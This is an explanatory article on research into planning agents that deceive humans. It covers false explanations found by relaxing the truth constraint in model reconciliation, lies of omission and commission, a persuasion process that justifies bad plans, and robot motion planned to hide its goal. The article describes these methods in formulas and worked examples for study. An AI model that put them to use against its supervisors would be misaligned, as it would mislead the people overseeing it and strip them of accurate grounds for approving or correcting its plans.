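# Whether planning agents can be designed to deceive humans, and how misuse differs from misspecification

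## What a planner is and how it can model what a person believes

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with programs for working out what to do. A planning agent, or planner, is a program that takes a starting situation and a goal and finds a sequence of actions, usually the most efficient, that leads from one to the other. It may run a robot or a piece of office software. Some planners also have a model of what a person believes. These planners can choose actions for their effect on the person's beliefs, and the calculation doesn't require the resulting beliefs to be true.

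In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati argued that planners can deceive people using existing algorithms. They attributed this deception to the misuse of models, whereas researchers on value alignment usually study failures that come from misspecification, in which the objective or model given to an agent fails to express what its author wanted. In misuse, the agent does what the person directing it wanted, and this use wrongs or harms someone. On their account, a robot can deceive without malice or garbled instructions. It may have a well-defined objective that its whole team shares and more information than its human partner has, and deception may be the most efficient way to serve that objective.

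### The planning problem

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) represent a planning problem as a list of five things, *M* = ⟨*F*, *A*, *I*, *G*, *C*⟩. Suppose a robot at the entrance of a building must reach a ward on the far side. It can take a connecting corridor or a longer route through an office, a kitchen and a store room.

- *F* is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the entrance" or "the corridor is clear". A state of the world is the set of facts that hold in it, and any fact missing from the set counts as false.
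- *A* is the set of actions. Each has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can act), facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false. To step into the corridor, the robot must be at the entrance and the corridor must be clear. Afterwards "at the corridor" is true and "at the entrance" is false.
- *I* is the initial state.
- *G* is the goal, usually only a partial description: the robot must end up in the ward, and the state of the kitchen does not matter.
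- *C* gives every action a cost greater than zero. Let each move between neighbouring rooms cost 1.

Performing an action *a* in state *s* removes the facts that *a* deletes and then puts in the facts that it adds, which produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the robot can perform every step in turn and the last state satisfies the goal. The plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the plan is optimal if no valid plan costs less. With the corridor clear, the optimal plan has two moves (entrance to corridor, corridor to ward) and costs 2, while the way round has four moves and costs 4.

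All these terms are relative to a model. If one fact in *I* changes, a plan that was optimal may become wasteful or impossible.

### The person's picture of the task

Kambhampati's *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives an example in which this relativity causes trouble. A human commander directs a search-and-rescue robot remotely, and both start with the same map. Fallen debris then blocks the shortest path, and only the robot finds out.

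If the debris is in the corridor of the building above, walking straight through is no longer a valid plan in the robot's own model, *M*ᴿ, because a precondition fails. The robot can clear the debris at a cost of 6 and then walk through, for a total of 8, but the way round still costs 4 and is now optimal. The commander's model of the robot's task, *M*ₕᴿ, still contains a clear corridor and a route that costs 2. She sees the robot turn away from the ward and go through the office, a plan that is optimal in *M*ᴿ but costs twice as much as necessary in *M*ₕᴿ.

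The two models can differ in any of their five parts. In this example, they differ in the initial state. Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a robot that avoids the obvious straight path because its protruding arm might hit the wall, a constraint missing from the observer's model of the robot. A person may also be wrong about the goal or the cost of an action.

The planner cannot read *M*ₕᴿ directly, so it has to work with an estimate. From here on, "mental model" means this estimate, which is the agent's representation of what a person believes about the task and about the agent. Sometimes the estimate is easy to make, as in the rescue case, where the robot can assume that the commander still believes the original map. When the planner is unsure about parts of the model, it can keep track of all the possibilities, but *k* uncertain preconditions or effects give 2ᵏ candidate models. It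 can also learn a rougher model from records of past interaction. The estimate can be wrong, which matters as much for deception as for helpfulness. A false story based on what the commander supposedly believes won't convince her if she has already seen a photograph of the corridor.

### Why a cooperative robot needs this model

Kambhampati describes two honest options for the robot when the commander is puzzled. It can behave as she expects by digging out the corridor, at a cost of 8, or it can take the way round and tell her that the corridor is blocked.

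The field calls the first option explicable behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues give a plan a lower explicability score the further it is from the nearest plan that the observer expects. They leave the measure of distance open. If it counts extra moves beyond the expected route, the way round is 2 moves off and the cleared corridor is 0 moves off. A planner that adds a penalty *w* for each unexpected move compares 4 + 2*w* for the way round with 8 for the corridor, and it will clear the corridor only if *w* is greater than 2. The total it minimises therefore depends partly on what the observer expects.

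The mental model is even more important for explanation. The robot could send the commander all of *M*ᴿ, but that would be a lot to send, and too much for a busy commander to absorb. Instead, it needs to find the smallest change to her model that makes the plan optimal there too, which requires knowing what she already believes. In this case, telling her a single fact is enough. Kambhampati's group calls this process *model reconciliation*.

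To help people, a robot also uses another model, its estimate of their goals and abilities. If it can predict where a colleague is heading, it can help with the task there or stay out of a doorway the colleague is about to use. It can also move in a way that lets an onlooker work out its destination early, which reduces the need for talking.

Researchers built this machinery for these purposes. Kambhampati's article grew out of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2018. In the address, he complained that the field's showpieces had mostly worked far away from people, like the Mars rovers, or against them, like the chess computer Deep Blue. He wanted planners with something like the "theory of mind" that psychologists study in children, the ability to represent what another person believes, even when that person is mistaken.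 His laboratory at Arizona State University built several such planners and called the approach human-aware planning.

The deception techniques came out of the same work. Chakraborti and Kambhampati report that all the cases in their 2019 paper derive, with slight modifications, from algorithms Chakraborti had developed as a graduate student to let machines explain their decisions and work better in teams. This is decent evidence that the techniques exist, but it doesn't show how well they work on people.

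### How the same model permits manipulation

An explanation of this kind succeeds when the plan looks right in the commander's model. The original explanation algorithm adds the constraint that the explanation be true, allowing only changes to her model that agree with the robot's own. A designer can relax that constraint, and Kambhampati notes that the robot may then bring the person's beliefs closer to a model other than the one it plans with.

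Chakraborti and Kambhampati give a case in which the relaxed version has an advantage. A searcher in an earthquake-damaged building is following a convoluted path, and a teammate who has only the old floor plan asks why. Rubble has blocked the direct path in several places. No single blockage explains the detour, so an honest searcher has to list them all. But falsely saying that a door on the left is blocked would explain the whole path in one message. Where communication is slow or difficult, the false explanation scores better, even though nobody wishes the teammate any harm.

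Kambhampati imagines an everyday case in which a personal assistant that knows its owner well tells white lies to get them to eat healthily. Sreedharan and colleagues worry more that people won't realise a system has a mental model of them at all. They give targeted advertising on social media as a present-day example, and suggest that users would be much more guarded if they understood that the platform was profiling them. The worry seems fair, though a profile that predicts clicks is much cruder than a planner's model of somebody's beliefs about a task.

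### Lies, misleading truths and silence

Calling any of this "lying" takes care because philosophers don't agree on a definition of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement need not be false. The prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall* lies by this definition when he tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, although the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

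Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a stricter definition of lying in 1977. For them, *x* lies to *y* when *x* asserts to *y* a proposition *p* that *x* believes to be false, or at least not true. To assert *p*, *x* must state it under conditions which, *x* believes, justify *y* in believing both that *x* accepts *p* and that *x* intends to contribute to *y*'s believing that *x* accepts it. A liar is therefore trying primarily to convey a falsehood about the liar's own beliefs, and lying differs from other deceptions because it is a breach of faith. The philosopher Thomas Carson objects that, on this definition, a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. The objection also applies to machines, since a robot that everybody knows to be programmed to state convenient falsehoods might no longer count as asserting anything. For a robot reporting to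 a teammate who has good reason to rely on it, the two definitions agree, so the simpler one is enough. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it.

A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define such half-truths in a logic of belief, intention and communication. The speaker communicates something she believes, expects and intends the hearer to infer from it something she disbelieves, and does not correct the inference. The robot in the damaged building could do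 the same by truthfully reporting that there is rubble beside the left-hand door.

Deception does not require statements either. Under Joseph Ellin's account, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, deception includes any action that conveys a false impression and any deliberate withholding of information that leads someone to a false conclusion. A robot can therefore deceive without saying anything, for example by setting off towards one room in order to be seen doing so and then doubling back.

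Sakama and colleagues formally define withholding *p* as believing *p*, not communicating it, and intending that the other party not believe it. The robot is withholding if it has skipped a store room and doesn't report this because the commander would order it back. This is not a lie on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. Under the formal definitions, however, anyone who lies that *p* is also withholding not-*p*.

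Whether someone has lied or withheld information depends only on the speaker, but deception has to succeed. If the commander sees through the robot's story, the robot has lied to her but has not deceived her. Sakama and colleagues therefore define deception by lying as a lie that causes the hearer to hold a false belief.

### Whether a machine needs intentions

These definitions are difficult to apply to software because nearly all of them mention what the speaker believes and intends, and it is contentious whether a planner does either. Sakama and colleagues stipulate that their agents may be humans, robots or computer programs, and give every agent an intention operator. This makes the definitions usable for software but does not show that any particular program satisfies them.

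Lying can instead be defined by its function. David Livingstone Smith's 2004 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes no reference to mental states and counts as lying any behaviour whose function is to misinform other people or to keep the truth from them. This definition is so broad that it treats silence as lying and erases distinctions drawn in the previous few paragraphs. Intention also ordinarily separates a liar from somebody who is sincerely wrong, so a functional account has to distinguish them some other way.

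A fairly good way to distinguish a planner's deception from its errors is to check whether it chose a message because of the false belief the message would produce. A robot with a faulty sensor that reports an open door as blocked may leave the commander with a false belief, but the falsity of her belief played no part in the choice of message, since the robot's own model also had the door blocked. With the relaxed explanation algorithm, the robot's model has the door open, and the planner selects the message because it predicts that the commander will accept the plan once she believes the message. Without that predicted belief, the message would serve no purpose. This test requires access to the planner's models and objective, but not a view on whether the machine has a mind.

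The older accounts may be closer to this than they look. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Feehan's definition strictly requires only that the liar foresee the deception, not intend it. A planner with a mental model can foresee deception in this sense, because it computes how a message will affect a hearer's beliefs. Someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness will still refuse to call the robot a deceiver, and may reserve the word for its designer. That use of the word is reasonable, but it leaves us without a name for what the robot does.

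In the following sections, "deception" means causing someone to hold a false belief, either on purpose or because the false belief serves the agent's objective. "Lying" is narrower and means deceiving someone by stating something one believes is false. A planner "believes" a statement is false when the statement contradicts its model of the task.

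## How a planner can search for a false explanation

A designer can make a planner give false explanations by taking a program that gives true ones and removing one restriction. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the truthful program. It searches for an explanation much as a planner searches for a plan, looking for changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best available.

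### The truthful search

The program takes three inputs: the robot's own model *M*ᴿ, the mental model *M*ₕᴿ and a plan π that is optimal in *M*ᴿ.

To compare the models, the program writes each one as a set of short statements, such as "the corridor is clear at the start" or "entering the corridor requires that it be clear". Other statements give the goal, the facts each action adds or deletes, and the action's cost. The difference between the models, written *M*ᴿ Δ *M*ₕᴿ, is the set of statements that appear in only one of them. The search then has four steps.

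1. Start with *M*ₕᴿ, unchanged, as the only candidate.
2. Take the candidate with the fewest changes so far and work out the cheapest plan in it.
3. If no plan in that candidate costs less than π, stop. The changes made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, create new candidates that each have one more change, and go back to step 2. A change either adds a statement that *M*ᴿ contains or deletes one that *M*ᴿ lacks.

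Suppose the robot has to reach the ward while debris blocks the corridor. The first candidate is the commander's own model, in which the corridor route costs 2 and the robot's way round costs 4, so it fails the test in step 3. The commander's model differs from the robot's in one statement, "the corridor is clear", and deleting it gives the second candidate. In this model, going straight through costs 8 because the robot must first clear the debris. The way round is now the lowest-cost plan, so the search stops and the robot tells the commander that the corridor is blocked.

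Step 3 requires π to be optimal in the updated model, not just workable, because the commander wants to know why the robot didn't go the other way. Researchers call the alternative she has in mind a *foil*. If π is optimal in that model, she can't find a better foil, provided she accepts the changes and plans as well as the robot does.

Only the rule in step 4 ensures that the explanation is true. It permits only changes that bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so in the worst case the search ends with a full copy of *M*ᴿ. The plan is optimal in *M*ᴿ by assumption, so a true explanation always exists.

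### Short explanations and lasting ones

Because the search tries smaller sets of changes first, it returns the shortest true explanation that passes the test, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a *minimally complete explanation*. After such an explanation, π can stop being optimal in the person's model if they learn another true fact. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one after which π stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person discovers later.

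Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. The operator doesn't see why it needs to tuck its arm. Three true statements are missing from her model:

- **A:** moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** moving requires a lowered torso.
- **C:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

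She does know that the robot has a separate action for lowering its torso. If all actions are weighted equally, the eight possible states of her knowledge give these results.

| Statements she knows | The robot's plan in her model | Explained? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works, but leaving out the tuck is cheaper | No |
| A | Optimal | Yes |
| B | Fails, because the torso is still up | No |
| C | Works, but leaving out the tuck is cheaper | No |
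| A and B | Fails, because the torso is still up | No |
| A and C | Optimal | Yes |
| B and C | Optimal, tied with lowering the torso directly | Yes |
| A, B and C | Optimal | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is A. If the operator later learns B, however, she will think the robot also needs a separate action to lower its torso, and the plan will look wrong again. Telling her B and C prevents this, and Chakraborti and colleagues give that pair as their minimally monotonic explanation. A and C would work equally well.

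To find a lasting explanation, the program searches in the opposite direction, starting from *M*ᴿ. It looks for the largest set of differences it can leave unmentioned without any part of that set ever undermining the plan. The remaining differences are the explanation.

How much the robot can leave out varies a lot between tasks. In block-stacking problems where the models differed in ten statements, the shortest explanations had two or three statements and the lasting ones had three to five. In a delivery domain with five differences, even the shortest explanations needed four or five statements.

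People explain plans in a similar way when they have a reason to be brief. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), students played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 students who had no instruction about length mostly marked every difference. Another 10, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The groups were small and the maps were simple, but the result suggests that the shortest explanation is more than convenient to compute.

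### Removing the requirement of truth

Without the rule in step 4, the planner can also return explanations that are false according to its own model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati work out how this search would proceed. They suggest that a lie might be shorter than the truth, easier to explain, or more readily accepted.

They distinguish two kinds of lie by what the robot does to its own model. In a *lie of omission*, the robot denies something in its model, for example by claiming to lack an ability it has. The name is slightly misleading because it normally means keeping quiet, whereas this robot makes a false statement. To find such a lie, the search moves from the person's model towards an empty model, so it can only delete statements.

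The Fetch robot can tell a lie of this kind to an operator who knows A and B but not C. The true explanation would be to tell her C, but the robot could instead deny B by claiming that moving doesn't require a lowered torso. She would then be back to knowing only A, and the plan would look optimal to her again. The lie works because learning more can make a good plan look worse, so removing a true belief can make it look better. Sometimes no lie of omission exists, because removing true beliefs can't make the plan look optimal.

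In a *lie of commission*, the robot makes up something that its model doesn't contain. The search no longer has a target and may stop at any model in which π is optimal. In the basic version, the search builds these models only from statements already in *M*ᴿ or *M*ₕᴿ. A more inventive planner could go beyond those statements. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point to a storytelling program that starts with an existing planning model and creates plausible new actions from related words and opposites in a dictionary database. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using a large language model for the same purpose.

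Whether the robot's lie is one of omission or commission can depend on how the designer wrote the model. Suppose the robot falsely reports that a corridor is blocked. If the model contains "the corridor is clear", the report deletes that statement and is a lie of omission. If the designer wrote obstructions as "there is rubble in the corridor", the same report adds a statement and is a lie of commission. The distinction helps describe the search but probably matters little morally, since the listener ends up with the same false belief either way.

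### White lies and true summaries

In this literature, a white lie is a false reason given for a plan that is in fact the best one. The searcher tells a white lie by blaming one door for a long detour through the earthquake-damaged building.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) also describes a short explanation that is true. The searcher could say that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map. This weakens the case for the white lie, at least in this building, because the lie's main advantage was that it was short. The search above wouldn't find this explanation, though, because it edits individual statements, none of which describes a whole region of the map. A planner would need some way to summarise its model before it could choose a true explanation this short instead of the lie.

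One could also object that the summary isn't the actual reason for the plan, since the searcher didn't use it when planning the route. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that someone could call any such reconstruction a form of lying, but they reserve the word for information the agent knows is false. Their usage seems right, because the teammate learns something accurate about the building and can rely on it later, which isn't the case with the blocked door.

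### The swimming-pool example

Chakraborti and Kambhampati show all of these options in one scenario. A supervisor, Dave, asks a robot inside a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot is in the engine room, and Dave has the original blueprint, which shows direct paths from there to the pool. The robot plans to go through the pump and fan room instead, and Dave asks why.

The route is the best available because rubble blocks the direct paths. No single piece of rubble accounts for the detour, so the shortest true explanation has two updates, each giving the location of some rubble. Once Dave adds both to his map, he can't find a better route.

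His map is still wrong in other ways. Later that day he notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in through the gap. The robot then has to tell him that rubble blocks that area too. Naming a different pair of rubble locations at the start would have been a minimally monotonic explanation. It would have prevented the second question and been no longer than the explanation the robot gave.

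A lying robot can manage with one update. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give three possibilities:

- There is no door between the engine room and the pool, and the blueprint is wrong. This is a lie of omission, because the robot's model contains the door.
- Rubble is blocking the door. This is a lie of commission, since the robot has invented the rubble.
- There is a Wumpus in the area. The Wumpus is a monster from a grid game that often appears in AI textbooks, and the robot has to extend its model to include one.

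Each of these rules out every route that Dave had in mind. His routes all depend on the same door, so one false statement about the door is enough. The real rubble lies further along, and each pile blocks only some of the routes, so the true explanation needs more than one statement. A lie has this advantage when the person's alternatives share a bottleneck and the real obstacles are elsewhere. It has no such advantage in the corridor example, because the true explanation is already a single statement.

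The lie is also less durable than the explanation it replaces. If Dave sees a picture of the open door, he is back to his original map and question, with a new reason to distrust the robot. Before he finds out, he may also act on the false belief, for instance by sending a second robot the long way when it could have used the door. The search counts only the number of updates, so it doesn't account for any of these problems.

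### Why the truth is easier to find

The truthful search only has to consider statements on which the two models differ, and each of these it can either correct or leave alone. Chakraborti and Kambhampati therefore put the number of candidate models at

2^|*M*ᴿ Δ *M*ₕᴿ|

for the truthful search, where the bars mean "the number of statements in". For lies of commission, they give an upper bound of

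2^(|*M*ᴿ| + |*M*ₕᴿ|).

Suppose the two models have 10 statements each and share 8 of them, so they differ in 4. The truthful search has 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The bound for the lying search is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, but this counts the 8 shared statements twice. Including or excluding each of the 12 distinct statements gives 2¹² = 4,096 models, which is still 256 times as many as in the truthful search.

Each candidate is slow to check because the program has to find the optimal plan in it. In the 2017 experiments on block stacking, the truthful search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three statements, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the test in step 3 with quicker checks, such as whether π works in the candidate and whether the plan the person expected has stopped working. On two of the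 delivery problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but it returned three changes when the exact search had found that five were necessary. An explanation found with the quicker checks may therefore leave the person still thinking of a plan that seems better.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that telling the truth is computationally much easier than inventing lies. This is correct in the worst case, but it overstates the difficulty of finding a short lie, because the search tries small changes first. In the example with 12 distinct statements, there are 12 possible single changes, so the program will find any one-statement lie after checking at most 13 candidates, including the unchanged model. Finding a true explanation with two statements could take 11 checks (the unchanged model, 4 single changes and 6 pairs), which is about the same amount of work.

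For larger models, the gap between searching for a lie and searching for the truth widens again, though much more slowly than the formulas suggest. With 1,000 distinct statements and 10 differences, a planner has 1,000 single changes to try when looking for a lie, compared with 55 single changes and pairs when looking for the truth. The search for a complicated lie would grow at the full exponential rate, but a designer who wants lies because they are short won't usually ask for one.

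A search that permits any change, true or false, has a larger space than one limited to true explanations, and it includes all the true ones. Its shortest message therefore can't be longer than the shortest true explanation, and is sometimes shorter. If the objective rewards only brevity, permitting lies can never make the score worse. For the planner to favor true explanations, it needs something besides that objective, such as a penalty for being found out or a rule against falsehood.

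### Persuasion without the robot's model

In all the cases so far, the robot has a good plan and gives a bad reason for it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that the search doesn't depend on the plan being good. Their *persuasion process* takes only the mental model *M*ₕᴿ and a plan π, and produces a changed model in which π is optimal. The definition no longer includes the robot's own model or requires π to be optimal in it.

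Suppose the corridor to the ward is clear and the robot takes the long way for some other reason. It can still tell the commander that debris is blocking the corridor. In her updated model, the long way is again the lowest-cost plan, although the corridor route would actually have cost half as much. The truthful robot gave the same message when the corridor really was blocked, so she couldn't tell the two situations apart from the message alone.

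This is more serious than a white lie. A commander who hears a white lie has a false picture of the building but is right to approve the plan. Under the persuasion process, she may be wrong about the building and also wrong to approve the plan, and a good fit between plan and explanation is no evidence that the plan serves her goal. The argument that a lie helps the team also doesn't apply unless someone has separately checked that the plan is worth defending.

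### What a designer has to program

Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that this kind of deception is possible within the existing framework but must be "explicitly programmed". The search procedure supports this claim, because the original program generates changes only from the statements on which a candidate and *M*ᴿ disagree. Someone would have to deliberately rewrite that part of the program, perhaps changing only a few lines, for it to report that a door is missing when *M*ᴿ contains the door.

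One exception, given in a footnote, is the information a robot leaves out when it looks for the shortest explanation. This omission follows from minimising length, so nobody has to program it separately. Once the plan looks optimal to the person, the robot leaves their remaining misconceptions uncorrected.

Sometimes a true explanation works partly because of those misconceptions. In the table for the Fetch robot, for example, the shortest explanation is to tell the operator A, which is enough only while she is unaware of B. If she also knew B, the plan would fail in her model and the robot would have to tell her C.

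This is a borderline case of deception. The robot didn't cause the misconception, and the truthful search doesn't look for false beliefs to preserve. A related method is closer to deception. The robot asks the person questions to find out what she believes, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that it can then exploit the gaps it finds to shorten its explanation. They find this worrying on its face, but legitimate by the usual standards for explanations, which are supposed to be selective. A designer uneasy about this can ask for minimally monotonic explanations instead. These may still leave misconceptions in place, but only ones whose correction wouldn't undermine the plan.

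The claim about explicit programming also applies only to planners that search over explicit models. Some explanation systems learn from people's reactions and have no written-out mental model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, notes that their explanations may no longer be true and may simply be whatever users find satisfying. Such a system could produce a false explanation without anyone having removed a rule against it.

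### What the listener must contribute

The method depends on *M*ₕᴿ being accurate. To concentrate on the search, Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because it would be cumbersome for a user to supply an entire mental model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one partial remedy, which is to look for an explanation that works in every model the user might plausibly have.

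Misjudging what Dave knows hurts a lying robot more than a truthful one. A truthful robot that makes this mistake may leave him puzzled, but he can ask again. A lying robot may deny the existence of a door he walked through that morning, and he would then know that its explanation was false.

The search also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. In the second part of the 2018 study, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether a robot's routes were optimal. They could get a true explanation in exchange for a small deduction from their score, and those who did mostly went on to judge the route correctly. But when the route was already the best on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort that planning takes for people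 who do it imperfectly. A plan that passes the test in step 3 may therefore still look doubtful to a real person. People who overlook a better route will probably also accept some lies that fail the test.

Finally, the person has to believe what the robot says. The formalism assumes that she does and simply adds the message to her model. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planning assistant, RADAR, that lets the user reject individual parts of an explanation. In their firefighting demonstration, RADAR's explanation includes two requirements: the commander must alert the fire chief before sending out rescuers, and also before sending out big engines. The commander accepts the first and rejects the second, and the program then revises its own model and its plan. A lying planner would have to allow for such refusals. It could do so by penalizing each change to the person's model according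 to how implausible it is, which would make the blocked door a much better choice than the Wumpus.

A listener who cannot check a false explanation and has no reason to suspect it may well act on it. *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) reports a small user study in which most of the people who heard a robot's lie acted on it.

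## Robot movement that hides its goal

People infer a robot's goal from how it moves as well as from its explanations. If its arm starts towards the left-hand bottle of a pair, an onlooker will expect it to pick up that bottle, and will be wrong if the arm swerves to the other one at the last moment. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa showed in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) how a robot can plan such a movement by itself. Their longer article, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), reports seven studies with human participants.

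They suggest uses such as warfare, but also sports opponents and therapy robots that trick patients into exerting more force. They add that a robot that can calculate how misleading its movements are could use that to avoid deceiving people by accident.

### How an observer infers a goal

Here too, the planner needs a model of the person, but a much simpler one than in the search for explanations. The model assumes the observer knows which goals are possible and expects the robot to move efficiently. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) turned this principle into a formula in four steps.

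1. Give every path a cost, such as its length. The observer expects the cheapest path but wouldn't be astonished by a slightly worse one, so let the probability of a path fall exponentially with its cost *C*, in proportion to exp(−*C*).
2. For each candidate goal, take all the paths from the start to that goal, weighted by these probabilities. Work out what share of them begins with the movement seen so far.
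3. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so approximate each sum using only the cheapest path in it.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the movement given a goal into the probability of the goal given the movement.

The result is

*P*(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) × *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C*(path so far) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

*S* is the starting point, *Q* is the robot's current position, and *V* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. *P*(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A goal is likely if continuing to it from the path so far adds little to the cost of going there directly from the start.

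Suppose the cost is path length. The robot has two equally likely goals, each 10 units from the start, and travels 4 units straight towards the decoy. It is now 6 units from the decoy and 8 from its true goal.

- For the decoy, the whole trip would be 4 + 6 = 10 units, the same as the direct route. Its term is exp(−10)/exp(−10) = 1.
- For the true goal, the whole trip would be 4 + 8 = 12 units, which is 2 more than necessary. Its term is exp(−12)/exp(−10) = exp(−2), or about 0.135.

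The observer therefore gives the true goal a probability of 0.135/(1 + 0.135), or about 12%, down from 50% at the start. The robot has covered less than half the distance, and the observer is already fairly sure of the wrong goal.

This percentage depends on the unit of length. With units half as long, the same detour counts as 4 instead of 2, and the probability drops below 2%. A designer would have to calibrate the cost against real viewers before using the output to predict what they will believe. In their experiments, Dragan and her colleagues used a different cost, the robot's squared speed added up over the whole movement, which is also lowest for a straight line at constant speed.

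### Three ways to plan a misleading path

To deceive, the robot looks for the path that keeps the probability of its true goal as low as possible throughout the movement:

minimise ∫ *P*(*G*_true | path up to time *t*) d*t*

The planner starts with the straight path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction lowers this total, with a penalty for getting too close to obstacles. Planning took less than a second for a robot arm with seven joints.

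Bending the path can hide the goal better than heading straight for the decoy. The length of the path so far appears in the formula's term for every goal, so it cancels out, and only the robot's present position affects the probabilities. In the example, the robot could travel its 4 units at an angle 35 degrees wide of the decoy, on the side away from the true goal. It would then be about 7.1 units from the decoy and 10.4 from the true goal. This widens the gap from 2 to 3.3 and lowers the probability of the true goal from 12% to about 4%. The minimisation produces this exaggeration without anyone having to program it in.

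Dragan and colleagues express three strategies as three objectives:

- An *exaggerating* path maximises ∫ *P*(*G*_decoy | path up to *t*) d*t*. With only two goals this is the same as the minimisation above, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
- A *switching* path maximises ∫ *P*(σ(*t*) | path up to *t*) d*t*, where σ(*t*) is a schedule of which goal to suggest at each moment. Their schedule suggests the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal in the second and fourth.
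- An *ambiguous* path minimises ∫ |*P*(*G*_true | path up to *t*) − *P*(*G*_decoy | path up to *t*)| d*t*, which keeps the observer as close as possible to 50–50 until the end.

Only the exaggerating path is designed to give the observer a false belief for the whole movement, although Dragan and colleagues call all three paths deceptive. If an ambiguous path works, the observer doesn't know where the robot is going but has no false belief about it, so the path is closer to withholding than to deception as defined earlier.

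### Reversing the sign

Dragan and Srinivasa originally used the formula for the opposite purpose. They wanted robots that clear a table alongside a person to move *legibly*, so that the person can tell early on what the robot is reaching for. Their legibility score is

∫ *P*(*G*_true | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. A legible robot maximises the probability that a deceptive robot minimises. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, make the symmetry exact by replacing *P* with 1 − *P* to get an illegibility score, so that the two scores always add up to 1. Their planner uses both at once, moving legibly for friendly observers and misleadingly for hostile ones who can see different parts of the room.

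When a robot has two possible goals, a path that hides the real one suggests the other. In the example, the 4 units of movement towards the decoy would have been an honest signal from a robot that wanted to go there, and an observer can't tell the two robots apart until one of them turns. A designer can make the legible planner deceptive by putting a minus sign in front of its objective, which is an even smaller change than dropping the truth rule from the explanation search. It would be hard to prevent this by withholding the technique, because the legible version is useful. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible movement improved performance when people and robots worked together, and raised people's trust and comfort.

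The legibility experiments also expose two weaknesses in the shared formula. In one experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Some of them watched a video of a dot, a robot or a human moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it once they knew which. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute this to the difficulty of finding the cost that each observer has in mind. When they asked five people how they expected the robot to reach for a bottle, each described a different movement.

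The formula's other weakness is that it doesn't limit how strange a path can get. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, the legibility score keeps rising as the path swings wider. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost of the path and tested seven caps with 320 people. Raising the cap made paths easier to read up to a cap of 40, but not beyond it. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who watched the first half of a path capped at 320 were less confident than those who saw the path capped at 40, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal. A deceptive path probably has the same limit, because an observer who finds the movement bizarre may also stop believing that the robot is heading for the decoy.

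### How people deceive with movement

Before building their model of deception, Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. Nine of the 11 layouts had two possible goals, and the other two had three. The novices also drew the path they would normally expect, and all of them drew a straight line. This supports the assumption that people expect efficient movement, at least for a disc.

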